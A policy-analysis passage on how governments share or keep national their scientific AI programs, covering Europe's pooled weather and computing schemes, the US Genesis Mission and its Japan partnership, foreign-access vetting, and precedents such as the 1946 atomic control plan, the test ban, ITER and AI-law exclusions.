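The member states pay for ECMWF in proportion to their national income and govern it through a council. They can use up to a quarter of its computing capacity for their own purposes. The centre publishes AIFS's weights, and it develops the underlying software, Anemoi, together with national weather services. Those services then build models for their own territory. Norway's model, for example, combines global data with fine-grained Nordic data to forecast local weather at a resolution of about 2.5 kilometres.

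Weather forecasting is unusually easy for countries to pool. Weather crosses borders, so each country needs the others' observations, and no country loses much if its neighbour also gets a good forecast. A model that designs proteins or predicts how metals behave under extreme pressure would be harder to pool because some of its uses are commercial or military.

### The "CERN for AI" label

People have used the name "CERN for AI" for two different institutions. CLAIRE, an association of European AI researchers, has campaigned under it since 2018, and Ursula von der Leyen promised one in July 2024 while seeking a second term as Commission president. The Commission presents RAISE as the result. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* calls it a virtual institute "envisioned as" a CERN for AI.

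In January 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a different kind of CERN for AI, a large laboratory that would build trustworthy general-purpose models and compete with the leading companies.

| | CERN | Frontier laboratory in the 2025 blueprint | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | One main campus near Geneva | A central hub with other sites | None |
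| Machines | Its own accelerators | Its own AI data centres | Reserved time on other bodies' computers |
| Researchers | Its own staff and many visitors | Its own staff and outside teams | Employees of existing institutions |
| Money | Over 1 billion Swiss francs a year | €30–35 billion in the first three years | €107 million in pilot grants, plus up to €600 million for computing |
| Main product | Physics results | General-purpose models | Scientific models and basic AI research |

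RAISE resembles pooled scientific AI, not a frontier laboratory. It doesn't much resemble CERN either, because it has nothing like the machine physicists go to CERN to use, which no member could easily afford alone. The nearest European equivalent to a joint frontier AI project is EFAI, the laboratory that seven countries and the Commission launched in December 2026.

The label "CERN for AI" can mislead in a treaty negotiation. A government might support the idea to get grants for its materials scientists, then discover that its partners expect a joint frontier laboratory. The label also doesn't imply a monopoly, since CERN's members have always been free to run their own accelerators, as Germany does. A joint project that banned outside development would therefore differ from CERN on the point that matters most to national laboratories.

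### What stays outside the pool

EuroHPC's rules direct its machines towards civilian work, and governments with nuclear weapons have separate computers for military work. France's atomic energy commission, CEA, simulates nuclear weapons on its own supercomputer in the town of Bruyères-le-Châtel. CEA is also to host Alice Recoque, Europe's second machine in JUPITER's class, at its civilian computing centre there. France will share Alice Recoque with its neighbours, but they can't use the weapons machine. The French armed forces ministry also opened a classified AI supercomputer near Paris in 2025.

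Health data stays under local control. Under the European Health Data Space, a law that will apply to most research uses from 2029, a scientist with a permit will analyse records inside a secure computer system and take away only results that don't identify anyone. A team could train a model on patient records from ten countries by sending the training program to each country's data, provided the finished model doesn't reveal individual records. This is slower than copying all the data to one place, but it lets governments cooperate without handing over the records.

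The EU also restricts access to the pool. The call for the European AI Institute excludes the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE and any company they own or control. For up to four years after the project ends, the EU may object if a participant wants to transfer its results or license them exclusively. The European Commission describes its policy as openness balanced by vigilance against unwanted technology transfer.

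European governments have pooled a good deal of domain-specific AI without closing their national programs. Norway still has its own weather model, Germany its Helmholtz program and France its weapons computers. This is encouraging for a joint project in which members would contribute scientific models and some computing time. It is much weaker evidence that they would agree to stop a national program, because no European scheme has yet called for that.

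## Which scientific AI governments keep national and which they share

Europe mainly shows what states will share when they give up little by doing so. The United States is a harder test because it has the most to lose from sharing. The Department of Energy has detailed rules on which foreigners may use its data and machines, and in June 2026 it made the first agreement to bring another country into the Genesis Mission.

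### Five checks on a foreign scientist

Suppose a materials scientist from a Japanese university wants to fine-tune a DOE model of metal alloys on measurements from Oak Ridge. The request has to pass five checks: classification, rules on sensitive unclassified work, export control, personal vetting and a contract.

The laboratory must first establish that neither the data nor the model is classified. The strictest category is Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons information. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is secret from its creation until an official declassifies it, even if a private researcher worked it out alone. Measurements of a turbine alloy would pass this check easily, but measurements of how plutonium ages might not. The request would then probably fail, since DOE can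 give Restricted Data to foreigners only under a formal agreement with their government.

A trained model is harder to classify than a dataset because a reviewer can't read its weights as they would a table of measurements. The model may also reproduce parts of its training data in response to the right question, so it is safer to treat a model trained on secret records as secret too. Even a model trained only on open papers could in principle infer something about warheads that counts as Restricted Data, because the legal definition depends on the subject of the information, not its origin. A laboratory can test the model for such information but can't try every possible question.

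Unclassified work may still be sensitive. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* lists three kinds: work under export control, research areas that DOE restricts in its "S&T Risk Matrix", and some information about nuclear matters, energy infrastructure and weaknesses in computer systems. Non-US citizens at the laboratory must go through a review before starting such work. The matrix lets DOE protect an emerging technology before export law covers it. DOE has limited the growth of such categories at least once. One stated purpose of its *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) was to prevent "overly-broad application" of the controls on unclassified nuclear information.

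Under US export law, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A Japanese and a Chinese scientist in the same laboratory may therefore need different permissions to see the same file. Research that scientists intend to publish is largely exempt, including much of what the Office of Science funds. Genesis makes the exemption harder to apply because companies contribute data and methods that they don't want published.

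In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. It would not have covered a model of metal alloys, which would have been trained with far fewer operations.

### Vetting the person

DOE must then approve the scientist as well as the project. In March 2026 DOE replaced its 2021 order on foreign access with Order 142.3C. Reviewers assess the counterintelligence risk that a visitor poses to a laboratory's research, as a law of December 2024 requires. According to DOE, they must first check whether the law bans the visitor outright. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this ban covers citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and applies to the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories. It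 did not cover the other laboratories, and Paul Dabbar, a former DOE under secretary for science, has called for extending it to them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the next defence bill added further limits on citizens of the same four countries.

Elsewhere, the main obstacle is delay. Jefferson Lab in Virginia, which studies the inside of the atomic nucleus and has no weapons mission, had to lengthen its vetting period from seven to 45 days for people from China, Russia and several other countries (Young (2025), in *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign Nationals*). Berkeley Lab must process every foreign visitor through DOE. Visitors from a longer list of "sensitive countries" need approval before arriving, and DOE added South Korea, a US ally, to that list in 2025.

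Even so, these rules mostly screen foreigners rather than exclude them. Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the national laboratories in fiscal year 2025, according to a letter to Secretary Wright published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026). The senators who signed the letter consider that a security failure, so the rules may well tighten further.

### The contract, and a way around the checks

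The last step is an agreement between the laboratory and the scientist's university. Under standard terms, DOE's user facilities give free time to researchers who will publish their results and charge the full cost to those who want to keep them private. Joint research agreements with companies usually favour manufacturing in the United States, which a Japanese firm may not be able to promise.

Contracts can also extend vetting beyond the laboratory. Until December 2019, DOE exempted universities doing fundamental research from its access order if their foreign staff stayed away from DOE sites. After DOE revoked the exemption, contracts and grants from some of its offices and laboratories began to include a clause that can require a university to provide information about foreign participants, according to Berkeley Lab.

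The alloy researcher would probably pass all five checks after a few weeks, but would need none of them if DOE published the model's weights. The Genesis open models go through one review before release, in which DOE examines each contribution to the training data. At the application stage, contributors send only descriptions of their material and specify how DOE may handle it (Department of Energy). After release, even a Chinese weapons laboratory could download the finished model. DOE accepts this partly because it wants to increase the supply of American open-weight models. Like China, the United States shares some finished models much more freely than the data and machines behind them.

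### What the Genesis order asks for

Section 5 of Executive Order 14363 provides for both tight control and foreign cooperation. It requires the Energy Secretary to ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for everyone who wants to use the mission's resources, impose uniform security rules on outside collaborators, and set policies on who owns inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. It also directs the president's science adviser to identify opportunities for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

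DOE can follow both instructions by vetting individuals strictly and choosing a few partner countries. But officials have more reason to be cautious than open, because they can delay a foreign project for months without breaking a clear instruction, whereas admitting the wrong person may break one. The order therefore favours a small number of well-prepared agreements over routine openness.

### The agreement with Japan

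Japan's science ministry, MEXT, signed a first statement of intent with DOE in January 2026, and they then agreed on fields for joint work. On 4 June, officials from DOE, MEXT and Japan's economy ministry signed a fuller statement in Washington that made Japan the mission's first international partner. DOE and MEXT each plan to invest $500 million over five years, subject to future appropriations, according to DOE's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026).

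That is $100 million a year from each side. DOE's annual share would be about a fifth of what the Senate's draft budget allows for Genesis in 2027, but not all of it needs to be new cash. Gil, who leads Genesis, said the commitment also includes computing, data, facilities and expertise (FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026)). As with the $5 billion for Genesis as a whole, it is hard to tell from the total how much extra research will take place.

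Eleven joint teams will bring together 12 national laboratories, one further DOE facility and 12 Japanese institutions. In one early project, the state research institute RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and Japan's materials institute will develop autonomous laboratories with their American partners. Another will improve particle accelerators. MEXT's *日本のAI for Scienceの取組と米国の「ジェネシス・ミッション」との連携について* (2026) lists the fields as of May:

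- biotechnology
- fusion energy
- physics "from quarks to the cosmos"
- particle accelerators
- materials with predictable properties
- next-generation computing, including AI, semiconductors and quantum computers
- autonomous laboratories
- advanced manufacturing
- prediction of water resources for energy
- edge and cloud computing
- AI for mathematics

MEXT also lists all 26 original Genesis challenges. The United States left all seven challenges on nuclear security and deterrence out of the shared fields, such as integrating the design and production of warheads and making use of historical nuclear data. It also left out two challenges about American industry, bringing microelectronics production back to the United States and leading in data centres. The two countries will still research semiconductors and cloud computing together, so the United States seems willing to share research in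 these areas while competing for the factories.

The absence of weapons work is weak evidence of what the United States is unwilling to share. Japan has no nuclear weapons and has promised by treaty not to acquire any, so it would have stayed out of warhead design even if the United States had no secrets to protect. The range of fields included is better evidence. DOE opened biotechnology and advanced manufacturing to Japan even though both are commercially valuable and Japanese companies compete with American ones.

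### Shared machines and unsettled terms

The most generous term is on computer access. According to MEXT, Japanese and American researchers on joint projects will have access to each other's machines on the same basis as local researchers. Japan's contribution includes Fugaku, RIKEN's largest supercomputer. Japan benefits more from this exchange for AI training, because Fugaku uses general-purpose processors and lacks the specialised AI chips in DOE's newer machines.

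It is unclear how equal the terms will be in practice. FedScoop describes the provision as giving each country's researchers the same permissions and approvals as domestic ones, but DOE's access order requires a review of foreigners that American citizens don't face. A statement of intent can't override the order or export law. A Japanese team will therefore probably get the same chance of computing time as an American one, but only after its members pass the security checks.

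Data is the main open problem. At the signing, MEXT's Yasuyoshi Kakita said the two sides were still discussing how to handle and share important data. The announcements also leave open who would own a jointly trained model. If a model were trained at Argonne on Japanese measurements and American simulations, both countries could hold a copy of the weights, but they would have to agree on who may sell access to the model, adapt it for military use or publish its weights. If either country published the weights, the other would permanently lose control of them.

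Some partners already work together. In their April 2024 joint statement on fusion, MEXT and DOE noted their long history of exchanging staff and planning research together, and their shared membership of ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. RIKEN has worked with Argonne and other DOE laboratories on AI for science since 2023. The agreement expands existing cooperation, so it is weaker evidence of how the United States would treat a country without such ties.

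Japan intends to keep its own program alongside the partnership. In *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership*, RIKEN president Gonokami (2026) describes the partnership as a way to practise "AI sovereignty", meaning that each country protects its own research and corporate data, develops its own scientific AI, and keeps a national computing infrastructure. Gonokami also wants Japan to become indispensable to its partners. In this view, a country needs a strong national program to be taken seriously as an international partner.

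### Other partners

At the June signing, Gil said he expected to announce more partners later in 2026 and that they would be strong allies committed to scientific integrity and democratic values. He had earlier spoken of "a limited number of trusted partners" at a meeting with Italian officials, which raised hopes in Italy (Decode39's *Italy among the key players in the Genesis mission*). In July, GovConWire still named only Japan as a partner. DOE appears not to have added a second country by early December 2026, though it has made narrower arrangements.

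In September the UK Atomic Energy Authority and Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory agreed to combine AI, computing and fusion expertise. The announcement, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026), does not present the agreement as Britain joining Genesis. Britain is also spending £45 million on its own fusion supercomputer, SUNRISE, so it is following Japan's course on a smaller scale.

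South Korea's main energy research institute has agreements with two DOE laboratories and held workshops with both in March to find projects that would fit Genesis and its Korean counterpart, K-Moonshot (Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *U.S. and Korea solidify AI-energy pact*). Possible topics include hydrogen, batteries and carbon capture. One of the two laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, designs nuclear weapons. Such a laboratory can share its battery models while keeping its warhead models secret, so a treaty that treated every weapons laboratory as closed to foreigners would misdescribe how they work.

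### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

The broadest cooperation among laboratories has the least government control. Argonne and dozens of other laboratories, universities and companies founded the Trillion Parameter Consortium in November 2023 to work on very large AI models for science. The founders included RIKEN, supercomputing centres in Barcelona, Jülich and Finland, Australia's national science agency, and chip makers such as Nvidia and Intel. The three American weapons laboratories also joined. No institution from mainland China was among the founders.

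The consortium's members meet in working groups to discuss how to prepare scientific data, train models efficiently and test the results. This saves work, since ten laboratories don't each need to invent a test for chemistry models. Members can then start joint projects, but each laboratory decides what to contribute and pays for it from its own budget. The consortium itself doesn't own a trillion-parameter model or a computer to train one, despite its name.

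The consortium shows that technical staff, including those at laboratories with secret missions, are willing to share methods across borders. It is weak evidence that their governments would accept joint control, because governments give up nothing through membership, and their laboratories can attend workshops while continuing their national programs.

### What the governments say about central control

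The United States opposes international control of AI. In September 2025 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He again rejected global governance at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The country's absence from the Paris Call that November is consistent with this policy.

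This is strong evidence against American support for a UN agency that could overrule US laboratories. It is weaker evidence against American support for a project that the United States would lead with a few allies, as in Forethought's plan. American officials also support some international arrangements. In the same week as Kratsios' speech, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, with AI helping to verify compliance. The administration has also promoted exports of American chips and models to allies, but buying these gives a country no vote on how the next model is built.

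China supports international institutions more openly. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The organisation would coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI. China did not offer to place its state laboratories, data or chips under the organisation's control.

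The Chinese and US positions differ more in tone than in substance. China wants a new international body and the United States objects to one, but neither has offered other governments control over its own scientific AI.

### Four reasons to keep a program national

Governments keep warhead models national because weapons work is secret, and an ordinary bargain is unlikely to change that. This secrecy directly covers only a small part of scientific AI, but it can spread to related work. For example, the Genesis models team is building one library of models for both DOE's civilian missions and the nuclear weapons agency, according to DOE. If weapons scientists improve a general materials model in that library, officials may hesitate to share the improved version with foreigners.

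Governments seek industrial advantage over allies as well as rivals. *Japan joins US Genesis Mission with US$1bn AI science funding drive* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji published in The Nation Thailand, lists keeping a lead over China as one purpose of the agreement. In a June presentation, MEXT argues that Japan must also tie science policy closely to diplomacy to secure its own advantage in the world. Governments with this motive might share a model if they could also agree on how to divide patents and sales.

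Fear of dependence gives a government a reason to keep its own copy of a capability, but no reason to deny one to others. Gonokami's idea of AI sovereignty and China's drive for domestic chips both come largely from this fear, and the US government's order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly a laboratory can lose access to a model. This motive is the hardest to reconcile with a joint project, because a monopoly on frontier AI would make every member dependent on one supplier.

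Prestige matters but is hard to measure. American officials compare Genesis to the Manhattan Project, and the American and Japanese governments both emphasised that Japan was its first foreign partner. A joint project could easily satisfy some of this desire for prestige by placing a laboratory or a famous machine in a member country. However, a leader who has announced a great national mission would be embarrassed to close it.

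### Sorting the fields

Present conduct supports a rough division of scientific AI into three groups.

| How widely governments share it | Fields | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always national | Nuclear weapons design and production, and raw patient or genetic records | The Japan agreement omits all seven nuclear-security challenges. France keeps its weapons supercomputer out of the European pool. European and Chinese rules keep sensitive health or genetic data under local control. |
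| Shared with allies | Autonomous laboratories, advanced materials, biotechnology, quantum computing, fusion engineering, and time on the largest scientific computers | The United States opens these to Japan. European governments share supercomputers with countries that join their programs. |
| Widely shared | Weather, particle physics, and finished open-weight scientific models | The European weather centre publishes its model's weights. CERN's experiments include scientists from most of the world. Anyone can download Intern-S1. |

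Fusion does not belong entirely to one group. China, Russia and the United States are all members of ITER, so rivals share much of the plasma physics. They are much less open about the engineering of a commercial power plant, and companies such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems have investors who expect a return. Biotechnology might move towards the first group if models became better at designing dangerous proteins or viruses, regardless of what the United States now shares with Japan.

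Whether governments share scientific AI often depends as much on what they would be sharing as on the scientific field. They share published results most easily, then trained model weights, then computing time, and they are most careful with raw data and control of the machines. For example, a government can share a health model abroad even when it can't share the patient records used to train it. A treaty that listed permitted sciences would miss this distinction, because the same science can involve a harmless download or a foreign team working inside a sensitive facility.

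### Would governments act the same way under a joint project?

The Japan agreement is easy to leave because it rests on a statement of intent and depends on future budgets. The Trillion Parameter Consortium requires even less commitment. States share more readily when they can stop, so they would probably share less under a binding treaty than these examples suggest.

If a joint project owned all frontier models, a country's scientific models might be the most advanced AI it controlled alone. Officials who now fund these models mainly for research might come to see them as insurance and guard them more closely.

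If the project's models were good at science and every member could rely on them, national programs would instead look like expensive duplication. Weather forecasting provides some support for this, because most members of the European weather centre use its global forecasts and don't run their own global model. But they trust a centre that has served them for decades and has never had much reason to cut one of them off. A new frontier project would have no such record and would control a far more powerful technology.

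Many of the American restrictions single out China and Russia, so a joint project that included either would face them from the start. A group of countries that met Gil's criteria would face fewer restrictions, but its members would still be unlikely to share weapons-related AI, and most would want to keep their own domain-specific models and enough computing power to run them. The United States and Japan will test this early, on a small scale, when they decide who may keep and modify the models they train together.

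## What governments reserved for themselves in earlier agreements

The agreement with Japan required neither government to give up much, so it can't show what a state would insist on keeping under a treaty with larger concessions. Nuclear agreements are better evidence because several directly threatened the work of national laboratories. Other evidence comes from ITER, in which governments shared a scientific project, and Europe's recent AI law, in which they accepted common rules.

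### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials expected other countries to build them within years. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on international control. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company, led its expert advisers, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

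*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) recommended that nations lose the legal right to do dangerous atomic work, which an international Atomic Development Authority would do instead. The report argued that inspection alone would not work. If every country ran its own enrichment plant and promised to use it for electricity, inspectors would have to judge intentions, and each government would want to be ready in case another cheated. Under the proposal, a nationally run uranium mine would be a violation whatever its purpose, which inspectors could establish much more easily than intent.

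An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems in making a bomb, or would do so after a small alteration. The problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning that into a weapon. An activity could still be safe if the quantities were too small for a bomb, or if the material was "denatured", meaning mixed with another isotope that spoiled it for weapons but not for reactors.

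| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Anyone | No use in making a bomb |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Nations and companies | Too little material, of the wrong kind |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Nations and companies, with some supervision | A few bombs would take two or three years after diversion |
| Mining and refining uranium | The authority | Supplies the raw material |
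| Enriching uranium and making plutonium | The authority | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority | Turns the material into a weapon |

Lilienthal's group decided against giving everything to the authority because it thought such a monopoly "would be hard to live under" and would lose public support. The group also wanted independent experts outside the authority to keep it from becoming insular. The authority still had to do its own research, because an organisation that didn't understand the technology might not recognise its misuse. Supporters of a joint AI project could use all these arguments for leaving scientific AI to national laboratories.

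The group estimated that every kilowatt from a safe power reactor required about another kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel, so the authority would have owned roughly half of all nuclear power. Scientific AI has a similar dependence. Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 on a general model, and the agents in the Genesis platform need a reasoning model to plan their work. National laboratories might have to get such models from a joint project, much as the safe reactors would have got their fuel from the authority.

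The test for safety fits AI less well. Safe activities had to be physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever their operators intended. The computer that trained a weather model would fail an equivalent test, even though the finished model would pass.

The group also warned, correctly, that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". Denaturing works for uranium, and inspectors still treat fuel with less than 20% uranium-235 as much less dangerous, but it works badly for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb that used reactor-grade plutonium, so some power reactors should not have been on the safe list.

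The plan that grew out of the report failed at the United Nations. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it in June 1946, had added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs before anyone set up controls. It also objected to an international authority owning mines and factories on its territory, since Western countries would probably have a majority in that authority. The Soviet delegation abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the Security Council never adopted it. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

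There is little evidence that the plan failed because it threatened national laboratories. It would have taken bomb research away from Los Alamos, but the United States, whose laboratories had the most to lose, proposed it. The dispute over sequence seems more relevant to AI, because the leading country would again want to keep its advantage until the controls worked, and every other country would have to trust it in the meantime.

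### The test ban and the weapons laboratories

On 11 August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "zero-yield" test ban, which would outlaw even the smallest nuclear explosion. This was a problem for the weapons laboratories, which had relied on explosive tests for fifty years to find out whether their designs worked.

Stockpile stewardship, a program of simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections, was meant to replace nuclear tests as the way to keep old warheads reliable. All the agencies agreed that the program would make testing unnecessary once it was complete, in about ten years, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). They disagreed about the years before that. The Defense Department wanted the treaty to allow tests of up to 500 tons of explosive power, in case an essential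 warhead developed a fault serious enough to require a redesign. Clinton's advisers thought other countries would almost certainly refuse. Clinton chose to rely on a withdrawal clause instead, and said he would be prepared to use it if officials could no longer certify an essential weapon.

Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, described this as one of several safeguards that "define the conditions" for American entry. The others covered the stewardship program, the upkeep of the nuclear laboratories, readiness to resume testing, and better intelligence and monitoring. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary (1995) promised in *Statement from Secretary Hazel R. O'Leary on President Clinton's Announcement* that stewardship would sustain the laboratories' scientists, engineers and facilities.

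The laboratory directors had a lot of influence over this decision. Clinton later said he could choose a zero-yield ban because they and O'Leary had assured him that the arsenal could do without tests. A president would have struggled to go ahead without that assurance, and the people who gave it ran the institutions that the safeguards would fund.

Much of the money went on computers. Simulating a nuclear explosion in three dimensions needed machines far faster than any that existed, so DOE started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative and paid companies to develop them. In December 1996 ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, became the first computer to perform 10^12 operations a second. Livermore's ASCI White had a peak speed about 12 times that in 2000, and ASCI Purple's was about 100 times that in 2005. The laboratories would probably have received some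 of these machines without the treaty, because Clinton had ordered the stewardship program almost two years before the announcement, during a pause in testing that began in 1992. But the safeguards made the spending part of a bargain, which gave supporters of the treaty a reason to defend the spending in Congress.

The bargain didn't win over enough senators to approve the treaty. A week before Clinton's announcement, the Senate had voted 56 to 44 to fund tests of the kind a ban would outlaw, and the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* predicted that the Senate would not approve a treaty. In October 1999 the treaty got 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 senators against. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that nobody yet knew whether stewardship would work. The laboratory directors testified that month and could not guarantee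 that it would. After the vote, the United States continued its pause in testing and the laboratories kept their computers.

Members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty share a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. They keep their warheads, laboratories and most of their simulation methods to themselves, although the White House confirmed in 1995 that it had offered to share some simulations with France.

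Offering the laboratories larger computers in return for their support of a test ban is probably the closest political precedent for AI, since a president who wanted to join a joint project would also need their support. It is a poor technical precedent because simulating an explosion does not cause one, whereas a larger computer would give a laboratory what it needed to break a ban on frontier AI.

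### ITER's division of work and knowledge

ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community. The text of their agreement is attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Members must build and operate one machine together but are free to build others. The director-general must promote collaboration among the members' own fusion programs. China, South Korea and the United States run national tokamaks.

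ITER's members contribute mainly components, each through its own national agency. Several members make the same kinds of part so that industry in each country learns how. This spreads knowledge widely but is a slow and expensive way to build a reactor. The original plan was to produce the first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule ITER's managers proposed in 2024, research would start in 2034. A joint AI project could hardly divide its work like this and stay ahead of outsiders.

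The rules on knowledge are more useful. They separate what members create for ITER from what they already had or developed elsewhere:

- A member owns the inventions it makes for ITER, but must give all the others a free and irrevocable licence to use them in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer them terms at least as good as it offers anyone else.
- Earlier inventions remain the property of their owner. If a member builds one into an ITER component and the project needs it to run or repair the machine, the others get a free research licence to that too.
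- Trade secrets have more protection. The ITER organisation may use them to run the reactor, but another member may have to pay for a licence or buy the finished part.

According to *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016), agencies and contractors declare their inventions in a shared database, which lets the other members see what they can license.

Other clauses of the ITER agreement protect national programs more directly. Members promise to use technology they produce or receive through ITER only for peaceful purposes, but they may use technology they developed independently as they like. No member has to transfer anything that its export-control laws forbid. After ten years, any member except the host, Euratom, may leave and keep the licences it has already obtained.

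These terms would suit a shared scientific model. DOE and Japan's science ministry have not yet settled who will own the models they train together, and they could agree that each side keeps its own data while both receive a permanent research licence to the weights. The same terms would be dangerous for a frontier model. A country that leaves ITER with the right to use a magnet design still has to build a reactor, but a country that left a frontier AI project would take a working copy of the model with it and could use it to start a rival program.

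Like Europe's pooled programs, ITER has never required a member to close a national program. It is also evidence that even rival countries will share a scientific machine.

### Exclusions in AI law

In 2024, the EU and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, each adopted AI rules that exclude most of what a national laboratory does.

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a company. It also excludes models that exist for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", and research or testing on any AI before its release, except tests in real-world conditions. An amendment in July 2026 kept these exclusions.

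The words "exclusively" and "sole" limit the Act's exclusions. A laboratory could use a materials model for research without falling under the Act, but would probably lose the research exclusion if it also offered the model to carmakers as a commercial design tool. The limits of national security are less clear. According to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, negotiators settled that clause late in their talks, and national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which includes ordinary policing.

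The Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI and human rights has similar clauses. A country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to an explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a system with both security and other uses remains covered for the other uses. Once a research system becomes available, the rules also apply in principle to its design and development.

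Governments may not have demanded all these exclusions as a condition of agreeing. In *Recital 24*, the European Union bases the defence exclusion partly on its founding treaties, which leave national security to member states. The Council of Europe's drafters copied their defence wording from the organisation's statute. The research exclusions are better evidence of a choice, because both organisations had the power to regulate research.

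Governments have been slow to ratify the convention despite its exclusions. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It needs five ratifications to enter into force.

These texts already concern AI, so their clauses would not have to be adapted from another technology. But they classify AI mainly by its purpose and use, which makes sense if the harm happens when someone uses a system to refuse a loan or identify a face in a crowd. In a joint project, the risks from training, and from what a model might do inside the laboratory before its release, would be at least as much of a concern. A national laboratory could arguably train the world's most capable model and remain outside the AI Act until it put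 the model into service. Copying these clauses into a treaty on frontier AI would exempt the programs that the treaty was meant to restrict.

### How strong is the pattern?

The test ban, ITER and the AI rules all let national laboratories continue their most important work. The 1946 plan would have taken some of that work away from them, and it was never adopted. Governments seem to reach agreement more easily when their laboratories are safe, but these four cases are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The 1946 plan failed mostly for other reasons, ITER never threatened any country's laboratories, and some of the legal exclusions were almost automatic. The test ban is the only case in which officials openly offered support for laboratories to win consent, and the offer won over the agencies and the laboratory directors but not the Senate.

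Some governments have also given up sensitive work without much compensation. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons. The army destroyed its stocks, and part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the main laboratory was, became a cancer research centre. However, the army kept a defensive research institute there, and American officials saw little military value in biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, partly inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992.

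South Africa gave up more. It had built six nuclear bombs, and around 1990 it closed the plant that enriched uranium for them, dismantled the weapons and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors compared the plant's records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. The government had strong reasons of its own to disarm, since the threat from Soviet-backed forces in the region had faded and it wanted to end its isolation before handing over power. It kept open its nuclear research centre at Pelindaba, which still makes radioactive material for hospitals. Giving up bombs and enrichment while keeping medical work was roughly the division that Lilienthal's group had proposed.

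States can close a national program, but these two did so when they thought it was worth little or had become a burden. Few governments see advanced AI that way now. A joint project would mean asking them to close their programs while they still expected the work to become much more valuable, and neither case is evidence that they would agree.

### Why AI is harder to divide than uranium

The inspectors in South Africa could rely on a method that doesn't work for AI models. Nuclear material has mass and does not multiply when someone copies a file, so inspectors can do the accounts for a storage site like this:

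missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a site starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80, it should have 520 left. If inspectors find only 511, then 9 kilograms are missing, and the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 8 could be enough for a bomb. The principle is sound, though measurement errors make it harder to apply at large plants.

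A laboratory that starts and ends the year with one copy of a model's weights may have made ten others in between. The accounts would not show this, because nothing is missing. Denaturing has no reliable equivalent either, because whoever holds the weights can often fine-tune away a model's restraints cheaply, whereas Lilienthal's group expected that separating denatured uranium again would take a large plant and a major engineering effort.

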